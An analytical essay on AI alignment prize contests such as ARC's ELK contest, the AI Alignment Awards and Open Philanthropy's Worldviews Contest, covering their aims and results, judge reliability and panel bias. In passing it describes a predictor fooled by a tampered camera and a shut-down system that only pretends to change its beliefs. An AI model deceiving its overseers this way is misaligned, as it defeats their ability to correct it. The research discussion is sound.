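cousin_it's proposal would have done little to solve alignment problems directly. Whether it was a better idea depends on what the prize was meant to achieve, and the sponsors of these contests wanted different things.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) gave solving the problem as its first reason for holding the contest. It wrote that it had explored only a small fraction of a large space of possible training strategies, and that many people might be able to contribute. The results were modest by that measure, since most entries covered familiar ground and nobody won the $50,000. A LessWrong editor who later recommended one of ARC's follow-up posts wasn't aware of any entry that ARC had found both new and especially promising.

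Karnofsky described the aim differently, writing that the contest existed "mostly to find potential researcher hires for ARC", the Alignment Research Center. ARC was worried that good candidates were ruling themselves out because they overestimated how much experience they needed. Karnofsky thought the main requirement in such a young field was a willingness to keep asking naive questions until the answers made sense. ARC also ran a hiring round in early 2022, while the contest was open.

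If recruiting was the main purpose, the lack of a winning solution matters much less. An employer learns a lot about a candidate from watching them propose a method, hear an objection and try again, even if the method fails. But ARC's published results cover only the proposals, not how many entrants it later interviewed or hired, so nobody outside ARC can tell whether $274,000 was an expensive way to recruit.

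The contest's main effect was probably to spread understanding of the problem. One participant, who had moved to Berkeley shortly before entering, later described the problem as one of the main topics of conversation among local alignment researchers in January and February 2022. People held weekend retreats about it and compared proposals over dinner. The participant guessed that at least 100 people had engaged with the problem, and quite plausibly more than 500. The participant had also invited a friend to work on it together, and the friend moved to Berkeley and later took a research job at Anthropic, an AI company.

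The same participant noticed some drawbacks. Many people never worked out how ELK fitted into a larger plan. For instance, they asked whether it was the whole alignment problem, or how anyone would get a powerful predictor that wasn't already dangerous. The participant also had some sympathy for the view that so much shared enthusiasm had reduced independent thinking. This fits with ARC's surprise at how similar the proposals were.

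Karnofsky spent 20 to 30 hours on his proposals, which ARC thought were worth $15,000. He wasn't excited about them as progress on alignment, but he had achieved his goal of understanding the problem well enough to find flaws in the details. If a strong entrant thought so little of his own proposals, the prize money was paying for something other than solutions.

The AI Alignment Awards' stated aims from the start were to raise awareness of alignment research and to generate new proposals. One commenter on the results wrote that the contest had been worth it because it had forced them to read more about how complex the problem was. The organisers hoped for this outcome with newcomers, though this is only one comment from 118 entries.

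Open Philanthropy's aim for its Worldviews Contest was narrower, to improve its own beliefs. By that measure the contest was the most disappointing of the prizes, because Schukraft reported little change in the judges' views. A funder may still learn something useful from finding that 135 attempts did not change its mind, but only if it believes its judges were open to changing their views.

### What became of the winners and their ideas

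Another way to judge a prize is by whether the winning ideas led to further work. Some did, and this is easiest to trace where a winner kept publishing on the same subject.

Within about three months, another researcher had worked with Garrabrant to turn the winning post from the first round, a draft Garrabrant might have abandoned, into a formal paper. The paper was public before the next round closed, and the co-author entered it for the prize. The two left out the AI-specific material, partly because they found it hard to agree on and partly because they wanted the paper to be useful in other fields. The co-author was already planning another paper on cases where somebody deliberately exploits the measure.

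Turner's ideas developed during the contest. His first winning post proposed whitelisting, in which the AI may cause only the kinds of change that people have listed as acceptable. Such a system may also try to stop everybody else from causing changes that are not on the list, a flaw that Demski had spotted and Turner called clinginess. By the fourth round Turner had moved on to a different method, which penalises an AI for actions that change how well it could pursue a range of other goals. That method shared the first prize. The results of the third and fourth rounds show an idea, an objection and a replacement. Research normally proceeds this way, but the process is hard to see in a contest that runs only once.

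Kosoy's programme also continued, but ALTER's prize for work on it drew only one entry. The essay had made the programme easier to understand, as the judges said when they awarded the essay a prize, but five years later very few outsiders were ready to contribute a theorem.

Among the more recent winners, Elliott Thornley's entry in the AI Alignment Awards has the best-documented later influence. It led to the paper in *Philosophical Studies*, and three years after the award Thorstad was still using the work, though he disagreed with part of it.

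None of this shows that the prizes caused the later work. Judges try to pick capable people with good ideas, and such people tend to do well with or without a $16,000 prize. Thornley's entry was already more general than the best-known earlier theorems on the subject and came with a training method. Thornley seems to have been thinking about the problem for some time, and the entry ended with a promise to keep investigating. Demski shared a first prize in the last round of the AI Alignment Prize and won an ELK prize three years later, but there is little reason to think the earlier award made him an alignment researcher, since he had been offering Turner useful criticism before he won anything.

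It would be better to compare people who narrowly won with people who narrowly missed. ARC's contest makes this possible, because it gave 24 honourable mentions of $1,000 as well as many prizes of $5,000, and ARC admitted that its decisions about which proposals met the standard were often fuzzy. Entrants just above and just below that standard were probably similar in ability, so if the winners were much more likely to be working on alignment a few years later, the prize would be a plausible cause.

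Even then, the comparison would measure only the effect of winning. It would miss anyone the contest drew in who won nothing, such as the friend who moved to Berkeley.

### Where ELK stands now

Soon after the contest, Mark Xu wrote in a comment under the results that ARC had spent about nine months on the problem. That work had mostly ruled out a simple trick as the solution, but ARC had not hit a fundamental obstacle either. He thought ARC was on course to make significant progress within a year of publishing the problem, or to understand clearly why it was hard. ARC would keep looking for a method that worked in the worst case until it found a basic reason why none could exist.

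A reader replied that ARC was wrong to require a method that works for every possible model. Many different models can fit the same data, so the reader argued that a solution has to assume something about how the model works inside, which ARC's standard didn't allow. On this view, the standard excluded the most promising approaches before anyone had tried them.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) changed its approach but kept its ambition to find a general method. Its index of its early posts lists a later paper on formalising the "presumption of independence", and describes this as an open problem then central to its approach to ELK. The presumption is the everyday habit of treating events as independent until there is a reason to think otherwise. Suppose two units in a neural network each fire on 10% of inputs, and a third fires exactly when both of them do. Someone who knows nothing else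 would guess that the third fires on 1% of inputs. If they then notice that the first two respond to the same feature, they should raise the estimate, perhaps to nearly 10%. Mathematicians often reason like this, but there is no agreed set of rules for when such an argument should change an estimate and by how much.

The connection with the diamond in the vault is indirect. If researchers had a good explanation of this kind for why the predictor normally forecasts a picture of a diamond, they might notice when it forecasts the same picture for a different reason, such as a tampered camera. This approach, called mechanistic anomaly detection, would warn the owner that something unusual was happening without needing a reporter to answer questions in human terms.

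Pedro Afonso Oitavén de Sousa won $6,000 in the AI Alignment Awards for a similar approach, which was to explain an AI agent through a series of simpler and simpler circuits, ending with one small enough to check completely. He compared the result to the approximate proofs that ARC was trying to develop. Ngo, who judged the entry, called it rough but thought several of its ideas could be promising.

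ARC's 2026 contest with AIcrowd, on predicting a network's average output, looks like a simplified version of the same task. ARC's prize money has moved to a problem several steps removed from ELK, on which it can measure progress. This does not show that anyone has solved ELK or that ARC has abandoned it.

Other people's plans still depend on solving the original problem. Elliot Nelson won $6,000 in the AI Alignment Awards for proposing that an AI should expect to benefit from being shut down, because its overseers would correct its beliefs and might then put it back to work. Ngo commented that making this practical would probably require ways to find out what a powerful model believes. Without them, overseers might redeploy a system that had only pretended to change its beliefs.

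On Manifold, a forecasting site where people bet play money, bets on the question *Will ELK still be a major problem by Oct 20, 2026* implied a 74% chance of yes in July 2025.

The result may be less informative than the title suggests. The question resolves to "no" if someone finds a practical solution, or if researchers decide that a much simpler subproblem is the one that matters and work on that instead. It resolves to "yes" if ELK becomes part of a more general problem. ARC's change of direction could fit either description, depending on whether one sees the newer work as a piece of ELK or as a larger problem that contains it. A user asked on Manifold whether mechanistic anomaly detection would count as the simpler subproblem, and the only person to reply pointed out that the main strategy for it relied on the kind of heuristic explanation ARC was studying.

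No test will settle this, so the person who wrote the question will decide, and its full title includes the words "according to me". Another user asked what would happen if ELK was still unsolved but the author no longer thought it important. He said he would answer "no" only if he had strong evidence, and would otherwise defer to the people who still thought it mattered.

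## How far can a panel's verdict be trusted?

Expert judges sometimes reward weak work and overlook good work. Potential entrants know this, so the chance of such mistakes changes how much a serious effort is worth to them before they submit anything.

### What judges' mistakes do to an entrant

Suppose a panel gives a prize of value V to good work with probability a and to poor work with probability b. An entrant who makes little effort produces good work with probability p, and a serious effort raises that to p + d. Without the effort, the chance of winning is pa + (1 − p)b. With it, the chance is (p + d)a + (1 − p − d)b. The difference is d(a − b), so on average the effort earns the entrant

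V × d × (a − b).

The starting probability p drops out, so a beginner and an experienced researcher have the same reason to work hard if hard work improves their chances of producing something good by the same amount.

Judges' mistakes weaken the incentive to do good work. Suppose the prize is $50,000, effort raises the chance of good work by 20 percentage points, and the panel rewards good work 70% of the time and poor work 10% of the time. Effort then adds $50,000 × 0.2 × (0.7 − 0.1) = $6,000 to an entrant's expected winnings. If a perfect test, which always rewards good work and never rewards poor work, replaced the panel, effort would add $10,000. An entrant who had to give up $8,000 of other income to do the job properly would therefore do so only if the test decided the prize.

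The sponsor could restore the incentive by making the purse 1.67 times as large, or about $83,000. But a poor entry already has a 10% chance of winning $50,000, so it is worth $5,000 on average for what may be an afternoon's writing. The larger purse raises that to about $8,300, which would attract more weak entries along with more effort. Better judging encourages effort without attracting more weak entries. If the panel rewarded good work 80% of the time and poor work 5% of the time, effort would earn $7,500 with the original purse, and a poor entry would be worth only $2,500 on average.

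The formula treats the two probabilities as fixed, which roughly suits a contest like ARC's, where every proposal that met the standard won something. When entrants compete for one prize, each extra entry lowers everybody else's chances. In Taylor's model of such a contest (*Digging for Golden Carrots*, 1995), the sponsor wants the single most valuable innovation. Each researcher's effort falls as the number of contestants rises, so the sponsor does better to limit entry. Most sponsors of alignment prizes could hardly have done so, because they were also trying to attract newcomers.

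### Why several judges are better than one

Suppose each judge's score is the entry's real quality plus a random error, and that the judges' errors are independent. Judge reliability, r, is the share of the variance (a measure of spread) in scores that comes from real differences in quality. If one judge's scores have a variance of 1, quality contributes r and error contributes 1 − r.

Averaging the scores of k judges leaves the contribution from quality at r, but it shrinks the error to (1 − r)/k because independent errors partly cancel out. The reliability of the average is therefore r divided by r + (1 − r)/k. Multiplying the top and bottom by k gives

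kr / (1 + (k − 1)r),

which statisticians call the Spearman-Brown formula. With an illustrative r of 0.3, three judges reach 0.9 / 1.6, or 0.56.

If the quality of 100 entries is normally distributed, the best will on average be 2.5 standard deviations above the mean. A panel that makes mistakes will often give its highest score to a different entry. On average, the top-scored entry's quality will be 2.5 times the square root of the reliability, because that square root is the correlation between scores and quality.

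| Judges (each with an illustrative reliability of 0.3) | Reliability of their average score | Average quality of the top-scored entry, in standard deviations above the mean |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 1.4 |
| 3 | 0.56 | 1.9 |
| 10 | 0.81 | 2.3 |
| Perfect judging | 1.00 | 2.5 |

Going from one judge to three improves the winner's expected quality by about half a standard deviation, and adding seven more improves it by slightly less. A sponsor who can only afford a small panel still gets much of the benefit, as long as the judges score independently and are about as reliable as the example assumes.

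### How often expert panels agree

The best evidence on this comes from NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. In 2014 its chairs picked about 10% of the 1,678 submissions at random and sent each to two separate committees. The committees disagreed about 43 of the 166 papers that completed the process, or 26% (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021, *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*).

That rate makes the committees look more consistent than they were, because both rejected most of the papers. The second committee accepted 44, and the first would have accepted only 22 of those. With different reviewers, about half the papers in the conference programme would therefore have been different. Committees choosing at random would have shared a little under a quarter of their choices.

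The two committees' average scores for the same paper had a correlation of 0.55. If each committee had three reviewers, the formula above implies a reliability of about 0.29 for a single reviewer. Cortes and Lawrence got a higher figure by fitting a model to about 6,000 scores. After they adjusted for how lenient or harsh each reviewer was in general, about half of the remaining variation was common to all the reviewers of a paper and half was personal opinion. But a reliability of 0.5 for single reviewers implies a correlation of about 0.75 between the average scores of two committees of three. One possible reason for the gap is that reviewers on the same committee discussed the papers, which may have brought their scores closer to one another than to the other committee's.

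NeurIPS repeated the experiment in 2021 with more papers, and this time the reviewers did not know about it. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023), in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*, found that the committees disagreed about 203 of 882 papers, or 23%. Random decisions at the same acceptance rate would have produced about 35% disagreement. Authors withdrew 118 of the 882 papers after seeing the first reviews. These count as agreements, and excluding them raises the disagreement rate to 26.6%. When one committee accepted a paper, the other rejected it 50.6% of the time.

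The most relevant result for prizes is how rarely the committees agreed on the top papers. Between them, they made 54 recommendations for a talk or a "spotlight", the conference's highest honours, but they agreed on only three papers. In 26 cases the other committee wanted to reject the paper. Beygelzimer and colleagues calculate that 88.8% of the top picks would have lost their place under the other committee, which is only a little better than choosing at random. The judges who chose six winners from the 135 essays in the AI Worldviews Contest had to be just as selective. The comparison is imperfect because the conference's chairs also considered whether a paper would interest a broad audience, but judges of alignment essays have to weigh similarly vague qualities.

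Beygelzimer and colleagues also asked the senior reviewers why the committees had disagreed. In 48% of the answers, the respondent considered the paper borderline. In 45%, the respondent stood by the original decision, and in only 7% did the respondent think the other committee had been right. For 24 papers, each committee was unanimous but the two reached opposite conclusions, so another panel might reverse even a unanimous verdict.

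Huang (2026) writes in *The Review Lottery* that there has been no newer experiment of this kind. Huang instead estimated disagreement from the public review scores of 36,113 papers submitted between 2017 and 2025 to ICLR, another large machine-learning conference. Huang used a statistical model to separate each paper's quality from the noise in its reviewers' scores, then simulated two committees for each paper. The simulated committees disagreed 20% to 25% of the time, with no robust trend over the nine years.

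When Huang checked the method against the 2021 experiment, it estimated 21.9% disagreement with four reviewers per committee, while the real committees had disagreed 26.6% of the time. The estimate was probably low because reviewers adjust their scores after reading one another's comments, which the model treats as agreement about quality. The work is a preprint by a single independent researcher and an estimate rather than a replication, but it suggests that the NeurIPS results were not peculiar to one conference.

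### What grant reviewers add

Grant reviewers are in some ways closer to the judges of an alignment prize, because they assess a plan before anyone knows whether it works. In *How many reviewers are required to obtain reliable evaluations*, Forscher, Cox and colleagues (2019) had 412 scientists score 48 real proposals to the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), with about 26 scientists per proposal. They estimated that, for a proposal's overall impact, three reviewers give a reliability of only 0.2 and twelve give 0.5.

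Pier, Brauer and colleagues (2018) got an even worse result in *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications*. They had 43 reviewers rate 25 applications and found no agreement about quality. An application's outcome seemed to depend more on who read it than on what it proposed.

Neither result applies directly to an open contest. All the applications in both studies eventually won funding, so the reviewers were comparing proposals that were all fairly good. Reliability is the share of variation that comes from real differences, so it falls when those differences are small, even if the judges are just as careful. Erosheva, Martinková and Lee (2021), in *When zero may not be zero*, demonstrated this with 2,076 NIH applications of all qualities. Reliability was 0.34 for a single reviewer and 0.61 for the average of three. When they kept only the top two thirds of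 the applications, their estimate fell to zero. The principle is sound, but they probably exaggerated the effect, because they chose the top applications using the same scores whose reliability they were measuring.

The largest recent study is *Why do reviewers disagree* (2026), for which Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues published their methods before analysing 134,991 reviews from four Norwegian funders. A single review had a reliability of 0.18 to 0.29, depending on the funder, and the average of the three to five reviews a proposal normally received had a reliability of 0.50 to 0.65. To reach 0.75, a common threshold for good reliability, a funder would need 8 to 14 reviewers per application. The illustrative 0.3 in the table above is therefore a fair guess for one judge, though perhaps slightly high.

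Some reviewers agree closely, but their agreement doesn't help a sponsor pick a winner if they give every applicant nearly the same score. *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions*, an analysis of applications to a European Union research programme, found that experts' independent scores were already very similar before they met to discuss them, but the scores were also generally high. Hesselberg and colleagues found the same pattern at one of the funders they studied, where reviewers disagreed least in absolute terms but had the lowest reliability, because all the scores were close together.

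The same analysis of the EU programme also cites earlier work in which panel discussion brought reviewers' scores closer together without making the final score more reliable. To get the benefit shown in the table, a sponsor should therefore collect the scores before the judges talk.

### Would alignment essays fare better or worse?

Some of this evidence suggests that judges of conceptual alignment work would agree less than grant reviewers do. Forscher and colleagues found that reviewers agreed most about the investigator, probably because they could count past grants and publications. They agreed much less about a proposal's significance, where reaching a reliability of 0.5 would take 17 to 21 reviewers. Judges of an alignment essay by an unknown author have little to go on besides its significance and originality.

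Expertise may not help either. Hesselberg and colleagues expected specialists to agree more than general panel members, but the specialists' scores differed about 15% more. Disagreement was highest in the humanities and lowest in mathematics and the natural sciences. They suggest that specialists notice more issues on which informed people can disagree, though specialists may also have received the most complicated applications. Experts on the shutdown problem disagree about how to define it, so their scores could easily diverge in the same way.

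On the other hand, an open contest has a wider range of entries than a funding agency's shortlist, which makes the judges' job easier. In *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise*, pairs of grant reviewers agreed about whether an application deserved funding 81% to 82% of the time for the poorer applications, but only 33% to 35% of the time for the top-scoring ones. Cortes and Lawrence found a similar pattern when they counted citations to the 2014 papers seven years later. Reviewers' scores had no relation to citations among the accepted papers, but among 680 rejected papers that later appeared elsewhere, lower scores went with fewer citations. Citations are an imperfect measure of a paper's worth, and the accepted papers were probably too similar in quality for much of a pattern to show. Still, both results suggest that judges are better at rejecting weak work than at ranking good work.

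If so, a panel's decision to award an entry no money deserves more confidence than its choice between $10,000 and $20,000. Verdicts should also be more reliable when the judges had something specific to check, such as ARC's counterexamples or Snyder's proof.

Judges who share a background may also agree for the wrong reasons. Cortes and Lawrence give the example of two committees that both choose papers by counting references, so their decisions would be perfectly consistent but wrong. Suppose that 30% of the variation in one judge's scores comes from quality, 20% from a preference that all the judges share, and 50% from that judge's own error. Any two judges' scores will have a correlation of 0.5, and a sponsor who treats this as the reliability of one judge's scores will calculate a reliability of 0.75 for the average of three. But quality accounts for only 45% of the variation in that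 average, and adding judges cannot raise that share above 60%, because averaging reduces personal errors but not the effect of the shared preference.

Outsiders can't easily tell how well the judges of any alignment prize agreed. The AI Alignment Awards, for example, published no scores with their results. ARC and Schukraft admitted in general terms that their choices were open to doubt, but a sponsor could quantify that doubt by having two judges score every entry separately. With the 118 entries to the AI Alignment Awards, a correlation of 0.3 between the two judges' scores would have had a standard error of about 0.08, which is precise enough for readers to decide whether to treat the ranking as a measurement or as one group's taste.

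### Committing the money in advance

All of this assumes that the judges are honest. A sponsor who has promised to pay only for good work has a reason to say that good work is poor, and the entrant may have no way to prove otherwise.

Economists have studied this problem for research in general. Taylor observes that a sponsor often can't sign an ordinary contract for research, because nobody can observe how hard the researchers work and no court can verify how good the results are. Conceptual alignment work is an extreme case. If ARC had refused $50,000 to a proposal that deserved it, the entrant could not have shown a court that the idea was promising enough. By then ARC would have read the idea and could have used it without paying.

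Entrants who foresee this will discount the prize. Suppose they think there is a 25% chance that the sponsor will withhold a prize the judges would otherwise award. In the earlier example, effort then earns $4,500 instead of $6,000, and the sponsor has to offer a third more money to get the same work. A sponsor who intends to pay also bears this cost, because entrants can't verify that intention.

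Taylor's solution is a contest with a fixed prize that the sponsor must pay to the best entrant. An outsider who can't judge the winning essay can still check whether somebody received the money. The sponsor saves nothing by understating the quality of the entries, and has good reason to choose the most useful one.

Such a contest also makes judging easier, since the judges only have to decide which entry is best, not how good it is. Lazear and Rosen (1981), in *Rank-Order Tournaments as Optimum Labor Contracts*, showed that paying workers by rank can produce the same efficient effort as paying them by measured output, as long as the workers don't mind risk. Many people who might enter an alignment contest do mind risk, which is a reason to divide the purse into several prizes. A student who gives up a summer for a small chance of $50,000 takes a risk that a foundation with many projects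 would hardly notice.

With a fixed purse, the sponsor has to pay even when every entry is weak, as Open Philanthropy would have had to in the Worldviews Contest. A fixed purse also does nothing about honest mistakes or favouritism, because the sponsor pays the same amount whoever wins.

The best work may also never enter the contest. Ding and Wolfstetter (2009) point out in *Prizes and Lemons* that economists usually assume contestants will submit whatever they produce. But a researcher with an unusually valuable result may do better by withholding it and negotiating directly with the sponsor, who can't credibly promise to refuse. They compared fixed prizes with auctions in which researchers bid both a price and a quality level, and found that the best fixed-prize contest was more profitable for the sponsor than the best auction, even when researchers could bypass both.

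Open Philanthropy's award to the Forecasting Research Institute could encourage researchers to hold work back from the contest. There is no sign that the institute held back its report to bargain, but a researcher who saw the largest award go to work outside the contest might reasonably conclude that the contest was not the best place for strong work.

Most alignment sponsors instead kept discretion over their verdicts, and they seem to have used it generously. ARC and the organisers of the AI Alignment Prize both paid more than their rules required. These sponsors cared about their reputation among a small group of researchers, some of whom they hoped to work with, and that probably restrained them more than any contract would have. An entrant who doesn't know the sponsor has less reason to rely on that restraint.

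A minimum score like ALTER's protects the sponsor from paying for weak entries, but it also lets the sponsor keep the money if the judges mark harshly, which a fixed purse prevents. Such a minimum is therefore most credible when the judges don't benefit from the saving.

Noisy scores also make a minimum standard less strict than it looks. Suppose three judges score the 100 imaginary entries, their average score has a reliability of 0.56, and the sponsor wants to pay only for work at least two standard deviations above the mean. About two entries will really be that good, but about seven will score above the bar, because errors push up some ordinary entries and there are far more of those than excellent ones. An entry that scores exactly two standard deviations above the mean has an expected quality only 1.1 standard deviations above it. The sponsor could set a higher bar, but would then reject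 more of the entries that deserve to win.

The fourth round of the AI Alignment Prize came closest to combining the advantages of these methods. The organisers promised to pay at least $10,000 in total and were free to pay more. Entrants knew that somebody would receive a substantial sum even if the judges were disappointed, and the organisers limited what they would spend on a poor field. Such a promise protects entrants as a group, but only better judges, or more of them, can protect an individual entrant from having a good essay misread.

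## Whose work do judges favour?

Adding judges to a panel doesn't correct a preference that they all share, so it matters who the judges are and what they already believe, as well as how many there are. Several researchers raised this with the organisers of the AI Alignment Awards before judging began.

### The dispute over the panel

In the comments under the AI Alignment Awards announcement, Jan Brauner wrote that the original panel of Ngo, Langosco, Soares and Wentworth would look "very weird" to machine-learning researchers. He had skimmed their publication records and found only one first-author paper at a top machine-learning conference, Langosco's paper on goal misgeneralization. Langosco, a PhD student with ten citations, had the most recognisable credentials of the four. Brauner knew Ngo, thought him brilliant, and expected the panel to judge well. But he worried that an outsider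 would see a community with hundreds of thousands of dollars and not one senior machine-learning researcher willing to take its ideas seriously.

Sam Bowman, who shared this worry, thought the damage to the field's reputation could cancel out much of the good the contest did.

Neither of them accused the judges of bias, but Koen Holtman came closer to doing so. He associated Soares and Wentworth with the view that only a scientific revolution can solve alignment, which he said was now a minority opinion among AI safety researchers. He wondered what would happen to entries that proposed something less radical, and volunteered to join the panel himself. Holtman had a stake in the question and would have balanced the judges' strong opinion with his own. He thought that his own papers and a few others had mostly solved the technical side of corrigibility, and he blamed the 2015 paper by Soares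 and colleagues for the "myth that corrigibility is super-hard".

The organisers replied that they had chosen judges mainly for their expertise, and that these four were among the few people who had thought hard about the two problems. Langosco was first author on the first paper on goal misgeneralization, and Soares was first author on a foundational paper on corrigibility. The organisers considered the panel reasonably well credentialed, pointing out that Ngo worked at OpenAI and Soares had more than 500 citations. They accepted that it had no established professors with thousands of citations, but thought this was fine because the contest wasn't mainly for established researchers. Several machine-learning people had given them feedback before the launch, and nobody had called the panel extremely weird.

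This didn't convince Brauner. He guessed that more than 60% of his lab would react badly if he showed them the prize and could get honest answers. Some would conclude that the people who worry about alignment, some of them rich, mostly know nothing about machine learning, and others that the alignment community looks down on universities and peer review. He conceded that the earlier feedback might prove him wrong, depending on who had given it.

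The 60% is one person's guess about one lab, and the organisers never said whom they had consulted, so neither side had much evidence. But Brauner made the stronger case about what to do. He had offered to suggest people who understood alignment and also had stronger records in machine learning. If such people existed, the organisers could have added one or two without losing the expertise they valued.

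The organisers invited suggestions, but the judges the AI Alignment Awards later added worked only on the first round. Langosco had also moved to the first round, so the two people Holtman had named made up half of the original panel but two thirds of the final one. Holtman was not a judge.

The published comments allow a rough check on whether this mattered. Soares or Wentworth wrote the comment on four of the seven winning entries, which together won $43,000 of the $61,000 in main prizes and included the top award in each contest. They were two of the three judges, so about 70% of the money is roughly what equal influence would produce. The panel also gave $6,000 to Ethan Perez and his colleagues for an experimental paper on existing language models, which does not call for a scientific revolution. Seven winners are too few to settle Holtman's question, and only the losing entries could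 show whether moderate proposals did worse.

### Judges who wrote the question

Judges' beliefs can also shape a contest before anybody enters it. The organisers built the shutdown contest around Soares's 2015 paper. They asked anyone who proposed a solution to explain how it dealt with the "core challenges raised in the corrigibility paper", and asked Soares to judge the answers. An entrant who believed, as Holtman did, that the paper made the problem look harder than it is would have had to tell Soares so.

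Elliott Thornley's entry, which won the most money, generalised the theorems in that paper. Its later publication in a journal is good reason to think it deserved to do well. But when an entry extends a judge's own work, that judge already cares about the subject and knows the background. The organisers left some room for dissent by inviting new ways of thinking about corrigibility as well as solutions to the problem as Soares had framed it.

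The Alignment Research Center wrote its preferences into the rules, including a "higher bar" for methods that only penalised a model's behaviour. Whether the higher bar was justified depends on how often such methods work. Suppose that 5 in every 100 behavioural methods are sound, compared with 25 in every 100 methods that look inside the model, and that judges pass every sound method but miss the flaw in a fifth of the unsound ones. Then 24 of the behavioural methods will pass (5 sound and 19 unsound), so about 21% of those that pass are sound. Of the methods that look inside the model, 40 will pass (25 sound and 15 unsound), so about 63% are sound. On these assumptions, a judge who finds no flaw in either kind of proposal should trust the behavioural one less, and the higher bar is correct.

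The numbers are invented, and the real ones were ARC's opinion. If ARC was too pessimistic about behavioural methods, its rule would also have made the mistake harder to discover, because it would have rewarded fewer of them and so discouraged people from developing them.

The best defence of ARC's rule is that ARC announced it. Someone with a behavioural method could decide not to enter, or could work out what would meet the higher bar. ARC also said that the most plausible surprise would be a way to make it computationally hard for a model to cheat, perhaps by checking its answers for consistency. Some later winners used consistency checks. When a judge has the same preference but doesn't disclose it, entrants who don't share it waste their time.

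Announcing a preference is fair to entrants, but it doesn't make the judges right. It may strengthen the effect of the judges' beliefs, since entrants adjust their work to suit them. ARC also advised people not to worry about cases in which the original predictor had learned something more complicated than straightforward inference, such as searching for ways to achieve some goal. Someone who thought this was the main danger had little reason to work on it for the contest.

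In principle, ARC's requirement that a $50,000 idea be new to ARC favoured people who thought differently from its researchers. A friend who had picked up the researchers' private discussions would have been at a disadvantage. But a new idea also had to seem promising to ARC or require a new idea to break. An outsider's idea is more likely to be new to the judges but less likely to look promising to them. Whether an idea was hard to break depended less on the judges' taste, because they could try to break an idea they disliked and find that they couldn't.

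### Do experts favour their own territory?

Experiments on reviewers suggest that judges tend to undervalue very original work even when nobody on the panel has a personal motive to do so. In *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016) ran a real grant competition at a leading research university and randomly assigned proposals to evaluators. Each of the 142 evaluators scored 15 of the 150 proposals. Random assignment matters because reviewers usually receive or choose work that suits them, which makes it hard to separate their tastes from the quality of what they read.

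Boudreau and colleagues found that evaluators gave lower scores to highly novel proposals and to proposals closer to their own expertise. The second result is the opposite of what someone worried about an insular panel might expect. Boudreau and colleagues thought that limits on how people evaluate new ideas explained this pattern better than self-interest did. Experts may see more of the faults in familiar work.

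In *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation* (2017), Danielle Li reached a different conclusion about closeness, using decisions by the US National Institutes of Health instead of an experiment. She found that evaluators were better informed about projects in their own area but also more biased towards them. The benefit of the extra knowledge slightly outweighed the harm from the bias, so replacing experts with impartial outsiders could make funding decisions worse.

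Li's result supports the organisers of the AI Alignment Awards, who put knowledge of the problems first. It doesn't fully address Holtman's worry about judges who share a theory, because neither study measured that. Soares and Holtman worked on the same problem but had opposite opinions of how much progress anyone had made, so judges who work on the same subject as every entry could still be hostile to many of them.

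The finding about novelty is more worrying for these prizes, since nearly all of them asked for new ideas. A sponsor can't fix the problem by recruiting judges with better credentials, and Brauner's senior researchers might well have had it too.

### Essays that disagreed with the judges

Open Philanthropy's Worldviews Contest is the best evidence that judges can reward people they disagree with. It handled its panel in almost the opposite way to the AI Alignment Awards. In *Announcing the Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*, Schukraft and Favaloro (2023) kept the judges' names secret so that entrants wouldn't tailor their entries to one person's beliefs, but published the range of those beliefs. The judges, all Open Philanthropy employees, put the probability of artificial general intelligence by 2043 at between about 10% and 45%, and the probability of an existential catastrophe if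 it arrived by 2070 at between about 5% and 50%.

In a comment on the announcement, the philosopher David Thorstad asked for a broader panel. He argued that like-minded groups tend to become more extreme when they deliberate, and that foundations ordinarily give their own staff one or two seats on such panels and fill the rest with leading researchers and other experts. A reader replied that Open Philanthropy wanted to improve its own thinking and was uniquely placed to say which arguments had done so. If the panel included a social conservative, for example, the reader said an essay might win with arguments that appealed to her but didn't convince Open Philanthropy.

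Thorstad answered that the contest could aim for arguments that are compelling, not just ones Open Philanthropy finds compelling. Another reader, David Mathers, pointed out that the funder could also commit to acting on the judgment of a more diverse group. That is a serious option for an organisation that suspects its own opinions are wrong, but the funder would lose control over its grants, which is a lot to give up for a contest with $225,000 in prizes.

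Schukraft wrote that he and his colleagues had considered outside judges but decided against them because outsiders would find it harder to represent Open Philanthropy's point of view. He expected most entries to come from people who already shared its basic worldview. He also worried that the judges would miss an excellent point from someone with a very different worldview because they were less familiar with its style and standards of argument.

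Still, the winners were more sceptical of AI risk than the judges, which is some evidence against the simplest fear about insider panels, that they reward agreement. This evidence is weaker than it seems because the scoring gave most of its weight to changing a judge's mind, which an essay that agrees with the judge can hardly do. The result also did not test the danger Schukraft had described. The winners' announcement directed readers to LessWrong for the comments on two of the six essays, so at least some of the sceptics were arguing within the judges' own community.

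The judges also showed an unannounced preference. Ted Sanders, an entrant, noticed that five of the six winning essays were about the danger of artificial general intelligence rather than when it would arrive. The rules hadn't promised an equal split, but he thought entrants should have been told in advance if the judges cared more about one of the questions.

### The complaint about the winners

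Some readers thought the results misrepresented the sponsor. One wrote under the announcement that Open Philanthropy seemed to be moving away from treating AI risk as urgent just when it had become most urgent, and was "really quite upset" about it. Another assumed the results only looked bad, but also wanted to know how the judges' views had changed.

Schukraft had already replied in the comments that the essays had barely changed the judges' views, but the complaint was that he hadn't said so at the top of the page. The announcement's warning about the winning arguments didn't include the judges' own views. Repeating the probabilities published in March would have taken two sentences and removed most of the confusion.

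Zach Stein-Perlman raised a different objection in the thread under Schukraft's announcement (preserved in a mirror). He had read three or four of the winning essays when they came out, though not closely, and considered one "methodologically doomed" and others very weak evidence. He feared that people would defer to a high-status funder and put the essays on reading lists despite the warning. Another reader blamed any such deference on the effective altruism community, not the funder. Stein-Perlman replied that contests do normally give people evidence about what is worth reading. That is hard to deny, since drawing attention to good work is one of the reasons to hold them.

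Zvi Mowshowitz, who had helped run the AI Alignment Prize, complained that the warning left readers unable to tell which arguments the judges had found useful and which they had rejected. He had published a rebuttal of the winning essay on financial markets, but had never thought of entering it, and was confused that the judges rated the essay so highly. A contest that asks for original arguments will tend to receive more of them than replies, so an argument can win and circulate without the best objection to it.

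The AI Alignment Awards handled this better by printing a judge's comment beside each winning entry. A few similar sentences about each Worldviews essay would have shown whether the judges admired its conclusion, its method or just its clarity.

### Entrants with ties to the sponsor

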